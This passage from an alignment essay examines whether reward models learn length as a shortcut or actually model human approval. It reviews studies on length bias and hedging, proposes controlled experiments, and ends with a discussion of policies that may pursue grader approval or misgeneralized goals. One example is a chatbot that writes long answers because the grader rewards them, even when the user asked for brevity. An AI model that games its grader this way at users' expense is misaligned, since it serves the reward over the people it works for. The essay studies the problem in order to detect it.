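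A more sensitive test gives the reward model the same short and long answers, $y_s$ and $y_l$, after an ordinary prompt $x$ and after a version $x'$ that asks for brevity. It then measures

$$\big[r(x', y_s) - r(x', y_l)\big] - \big[r(x, y_s) - r(x, y_l)\big]$$

Anything about the two answers that affects the score equally under both prompts cancels out, so a rule that scores only length gives zero. The raters in the example choose the short answer 44.3 percent of the time after the ordinary prompt and 90 percent after the other, a shift of 2.43 in log-odds. A reward model that matched their approval would show the same shift. A value between zero and 2.43 would suggest that the model had learned only part of how raters respond to the request.

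*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It reports that fine-tuned models struggle to follow explicit length instructions, even though length strongly affects how they model preferences. This is more what we would expect if the models had learned a rule about length than if they had learned to model approval. However, a model that gives weight to the request could still break a 50-word limit because it judges length poorly.

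Cai and colleagues then trained on an augmented dataset with a modified Bradley-Terry model, which reduced length bias and improved adherence to length instructions. The network could evidently learn to take a length request into account. Ordinary preference data may contain too few such requests for it to learn this, much as the video game contained too few levels with the coin in another place.

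### Length preferences that depend on the question

Most prompts don't specify a length, but people may still want longer answers to some than to others. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that methods for removing length bias lose accuracy because they treat every question alike. They expect people to want a long answer to "Explain to me like I'm five" and a short one to "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?"

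Their reward model produces a quality score, a length score and a weight for the length score that depends only on the prompt. They trained it on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight language model, and compared it with a standard reward model, one trained on length-balanced data, and one built with the *ODIN* method.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer | Errors on other pairs |
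|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the rater had chosen the shorter answer, although they describe the two groups, "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive", as kinds of question. A faithful reward model would also do badly on the "length-neutral" pairs, where the rater chose the shorter answer. If the answers were equally good and raters chose the longer one 55.7 percent of the time, the model would prefer the longer answer in every pair, so it would be wrong on all the "length-neutral" pairs and right on all the others. The standard model's uneven errors therefore do not show that it missed differences between questions.

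The overall accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the error rates. Together they imply that the second group made up between 50 and 61 percent of the test pairs, depending on the reward model, but the share should be the same for all four models.

The prompt-dependent model leads the standard one by only one point, and it often did worse in other tests. The standard model was more accurate with a larger Vicuna model (63.3 versus 62.9 percent), with Llama 3 (64.5 versus 63.3 percent), and on the Stack data (60.7 versus 59.1 percent). The prompt-dependent model was more accurate on a set of Anthropic's conversations (65.1 versus 63.4 percent). If raters' preference for length varied greatly with the question, and the prompt revealed it, one would expect a larger and more consistent gain.

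Another of their tests does group the data by topic, using Reddit questions about academia, cooking, baking and law. For each topic, the researchers lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed. The correlation between human ratings and length differed between topics. The prompt-dependent model's reliance on length followed these differences more closely than the other models' reliance, while the standard model relied on length more heavily on every topic.

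This is some evidence that people's preference for length depends on the question and that standard training captures the variation poorly. But there were only four topics, and the human figure does not control for quality, so longer legal answers may get better ratings because they cover more of the law. The two measures also have different units, so comparing them can show whether the models and people follow the same pattern, but not whether the models give length the right weight.

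The prompt-dependent reward model showed a clearer advantage in policy training. The policy trained with it averaged 228 tokens per answer, compared with 261 for the standard policy. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37 percent of the time and the standard policy's 28 percent, with ties in the rest. The policy trained on balanced data averaged only 125 tokens and lost to the standard policy, 25 percent to 45 percent. GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers, but the policy it preferred to the standard one wrote shorter answers on average.

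### What a fair test would need

These results are evidence about whether reward models track approval or length, but they provide little evidence about whether training can attach a score to the value concept, because training on biased labels penalises a network for doing so. In the worked example, a network that tracked value would have an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.687 for one that faithfully fitted the raters' labels.

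A fair test would use labels that the value concept fits at least as well as any rival concept. Tyre raises a similar case, in which the raters are omniscient. Wentworth agrees that the problem of biased ratings would then mostly go away. But if "happy humans" and "ratings indicating happy humans" matched perfectly during training, the data would not determine which one became the AI's goal. That would depend on other factors, such as a preference for simpler goals.

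Researchers could test this on a small scale in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They could use the concise and verbose solutions in *One Bias After Another* to train a reward model on pairs in which the correct solution always wins and is always longer, so that correctness and length fit the labels equally well. They would then test the model on pairs in which the correct solution is shorter. If it scored the longer, wrong solutions higher, that would show an inductive bias towards length, since the training labels contained no errors.

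Researchers could then make the correct solution the shorter one in 5 percent of training pairs. Correctness would fit the labels better than length, so if the model still followed length, that would be stronger evidence that it had missed the value concept.

The network must also be able to recognise correct solutions. Researchers could check this by training the same network on pairs of equal length. If it did no better than guessing, its reliance on length in the main experiment would show only that it had nothing better to use. They could also reverse the lengths, so that the correct solution was always shorter during training, to test whether the network favoured long text in particular or any easy cue.

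The same paper's result on hedging bears more directly on the value concept. A wrong answer does less harm if it begins "I'm not entirely sure", because the reader has a reason to check it. All five reward models nevertheless preferred wrong answers without the warning. The researchers then removed the direction in each network's activations that represented hedging. Afterwards, the models favoured direct answers on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers where they had not. The networks apparently contained information about when a warning was appropriate, but it had had little effect on their scores.

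Human raters did not judge these pairs, so the network's preference for confident answers could be a faithful fit to labels from people who like confidence. The result still suggests that a network can represent something relevant to value without its score depending on it.

### From a score to a goal

A reward model only assigns each text a score, while Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's warnings concern an AI that plans. A policy trained on those scores may pursue something other than what the reward model tracks.

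Yudkowsky argues in a separate item on his list that even long training on an exact objective need not create a system that pursues that objective in new circumstances. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. By the same reasoning, a policy might pursue something else even if its reward model perfectly captured the value concept, and a policy trained on a biased reward model need not end up pursuing approval.

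A chatbot that writes long answers could have a habit of length, a goal of pleasing its raters, or a goal of helping the user combined with a mistaken belief about what helps. Prompts in which the user and the grader favor different lengths could separate these. If the user asks for a short answer and the context mentions that the grader rewards long ones, a chatbot that aims for approval would write a long answer, while one that aims to help would write a short one. If the user asks for a full explanation and the grader rewards brevity, a chatbot that aims for approval would write a short answer, while one with a habit of length would still write a long one.

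Wentworth and Tyre disagree about which of these to expect. Wentworth argues that an AI is general to the extent that it searches for plans that achieve some internal concept, so training on ratings gives it a target to search for. Tyre guesses that GPT-4, which was already fairly general, was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. In Davis's debate, Simplicia similarly doubts that a language model contains a separate agent using its knowledge to get a high score. On her view, training on biased ratings would make long answers more likely without creating any desire for approval.
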